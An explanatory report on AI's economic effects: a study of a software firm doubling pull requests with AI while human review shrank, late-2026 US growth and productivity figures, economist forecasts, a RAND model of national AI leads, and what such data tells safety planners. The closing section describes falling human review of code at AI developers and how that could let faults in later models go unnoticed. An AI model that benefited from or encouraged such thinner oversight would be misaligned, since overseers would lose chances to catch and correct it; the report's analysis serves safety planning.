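In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their completed pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. It compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same.

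Monthly pull requests per active developer rose by a factor of 2.09, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI alone raised output by a factor of between about 1.5 and 2.09. The range is wide because part of the increase reached all developers at once in early 2026, and the data can't show whether AI caused that part.

The gains were uneven and took time to appear. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they first used AI, and rose further as they gained experience. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. AI increased output by 44% in codebases begun since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, an increase small enough that it could be due to chance. This suggests that banks and hospitals with decades-old software may benefit less.

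Human reviewers couldn't keep up as the company's pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number and the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The company partly relieved this bottleneck by giving much of the work to AI reviewers, which checked 84% of pull requests by the end, up from 19%. The share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%.

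The share of changes that developers had to undo did not rise, so quality probably did not collapse, although this measure would miss damage that appears more slowly. Pull requests became larger, which suggests that staff were not just splitting their work to meet the target. But He and colleagues did not measure whether customers got twice as much value. The company also had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so most firms should expect smaller gains.

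### Growth, productivity and jobs in late 2026

US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). *Productivity and Costs* (2026), from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, reports that output per hour in businesses outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020. Hours worked did not change, and workers' share of output fell to 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. We would expect to see much the same pattern if AI were replacing labour.

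But one quarter is weak evidence. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) shows growth jumping from 0.1% to 4% between the first two quarters of 2025 and falling to 0.2% by the end of that year. Statisticians revised the latest growth figure by 0.9 percentage points within a month. Over the year to the third quarter, productivity rose 2.4%, up from the first estimate in BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Since the end of 2019, it has grown by 2.3% a year, barely above the 2.2% average since 1947.

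AI also adds to growth through construction and equipment, before anyone uses it to work faster. Business investment in information processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter, according to the first estimate in Wiseman's *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026). A new data centre counts towards GDP even if it stands idle. But Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) points out that much of the AI spending went on imports, which GDP excludes, so its net contribution was smaller.

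Economists disagree about how much AI has raised productivity. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge the effect small so far and attribute the recent improvement mainly to causes that predate generative AI. By contrast, the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) shows that productivity in the information sector has grown much faster than usual since generative AI appeared, and much faster than in the economy as a whole. Both can be right, because one fast-growing sector may move the national average very little.

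*AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), a Chinese news report, quotes two economists on whether AI has raised productivity. Jason Furman, a former White House adviser, thinks AI may have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. By his figures, productivity grew about 14% over that time, so AI would account for roughly a thirtieth of the growth. Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD sees no "AI miracle" in the data. He was speaking in July and cited a slowdown in 2026, which then reversed in the third quarter.

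The effect on jobs also looks small. Total hours worked rose 0.2% over the year, and Carollo and colleagues call the labour-market evidence mixed. Furman sees some disruption among young workers and in particular industries. He also suggests that averages could hide larger effects, because some firms are temporarily less productive while paying staff to learn the tools, most hardly use AI, and perhaps a tenth have worked out how to gain from it.

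### What economists expect if AI advances rapidly

A growth forecast has to start from what firms have deployed and which tasks remain slow. A rough calculation multiplies three numbers:

*gain in output = share of all costs spent on the task × share of that work where firms use AI × share of the cost saved*

As an invented example, suppose programming makes up 2% of the economy's costs, firms use AI for half of it, and AI cuts the cost of that half by a quarter, net of reviewing and testing costs. This raises output once, by 0.25%. Spread over five years, the gain adds 0.05 percentage points a year to growth. A better model could save more or take on other tasks, but only where firms use it, and slow steps such as reviewing and testing would still limit the gain.

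Economists surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* seem to reason this way. Between October 2025 and February 2026, 69 of them forecast economic growth, both under the AI progress they expected and under an assumed rapid advance. In the rapid scenario, AI can run a company as well as a highly competent chief executive by 2030, and robots do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people.

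The median forecast for annual US growth rose only from 2.5% to 3.5% in 2050, though that would still make the economy 25% larger in 2050 than it would otherwise be. The economists were very unsure, with an 80% range of 1% to 7% growth in the rapid scenario. They cited the decades-long delays with electricity and computers, shortages of power and chips, and tasks that still depend on people. Delays of that length seem less likely if robots can build power stations and AI can reorganise firms, so 3.5% may be too low. Some economists also mentioned war, social collapse or existential risk, any of which could reduce growth, so a low growth forecast can reflect an expected disaster as well as a disappointing technology.

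The economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance. If their median forecasts are treated as averages, raising that chance to 50% would lift expected growth only from 2.5% to about 2.9%. Someone preparing for a possible AI takeover would have to change their plans far more in response to the same increase.

### RAND's model of a national lead

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, published by the research organisation RAND, models two rival blocs of countries with AI that can do any human job. The model separately tracks the quality of each bloc's technology, how much labour it gets from deploying AI, its computer hardware and, where investment responds slowly, its other capital. If each gap is the logarithm of the ratio between the blocs, then

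*income gap = 0.3 × capital gap + 0.7 × (technology gap + deployment gap)*

A bloc with technology twice as good as its rival's has about 1.6 times the rival's income if the two have equal capital and deployment. If the rival instead gets twice as much labour from deploying AI, their incomes are equal, so a country can have the best models without an economic lead.

The gaps also affect each other. Better AI encourages deployment, experience from deployment improves AI, and higher income pays for hardware. In the simulations, the blocs returned to balance only about a fifth of the time. That fraction is not a forecast, because Sytsma drew the rate at which a technology lead reinforces itself uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50. Any positive rate makes the gap keep growing, so about five eighths of the simulations had to diverge.

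Sytsma took simulations in which the leader became 100 times as rich as its rival, and added restrictions on the leader's chips and infrastructure once it was five times as rich. Medium-strength restrictions kept the gap below a hundredfold for the full 20 years in 68% of cases where the lead came from reinvesting income in hardware or learning from deployment, but in only 6% of cases where the technology lead was self-reinforcing. A government that watched only income would see the same fivefold gap in both cases and could not tell whether restrictions were likely to work.

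The model assumes that AI works reliably and leaves out misuse and loss of control, so it can't say when AI becomes dangerous.

### What economic data can tell safety planners

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that attackers can skip most of the steps that reduce programmers' gains from AI. In April 2026, the software company reached its target of doubling output, and Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview's hacking capabilities. US growth that quarter was an ordinary 2.2%.

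Even detailed records of programmers' work may not show when a capability arrived. A study by He and colleagues found no clear extra gain among AI users after three major model releases, though too few non-users remained for a precise comparison. In the much larger GitHub sample, Demirer and colleagues found that coding activity changed after major model launches. Coding activity is thus a better signal than GDP, but neither would reveal a model that its developer had not released.

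Suppose a planner thinks a dangerous capability is equally likely to be two years away or ten, and that the chance of ordinary growth today is 95% in the two-year case and 99% in the ten-year case. Seeing ordinary growth should then lower the planner's probability for the two-year case from 50% to 49%. Seeing a sharp acceleration, which has a 5% chance in the two-year case and a 1% chance in the ten-year case, would raise it to 83%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a boom could be a useful warning even though ordinary growth is only weak evidence that the danger is far off.

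Revenue and investment are more useful for predicting future capabilities. Customers' payments help fund research, and some of the computers that companies are buying now will train later models, so a sustained fall in investment would be a good reason to expect slower progress. But it would not make existing models less capable, and a company could still find better algorithms for the chips it already has. The national figures also don't separate chips that train models from chips that serve customers.

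Productivity can even rise because people check less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code had fallen by about half since early 2024, and human review tended to be rarer where signs of automation were more common. Public code may differ from what these organisations write internally. But if a company automating its AI research cut human review in the same way, its output per employee would rise while its staff had fewer chances to notice a fault in the next model.
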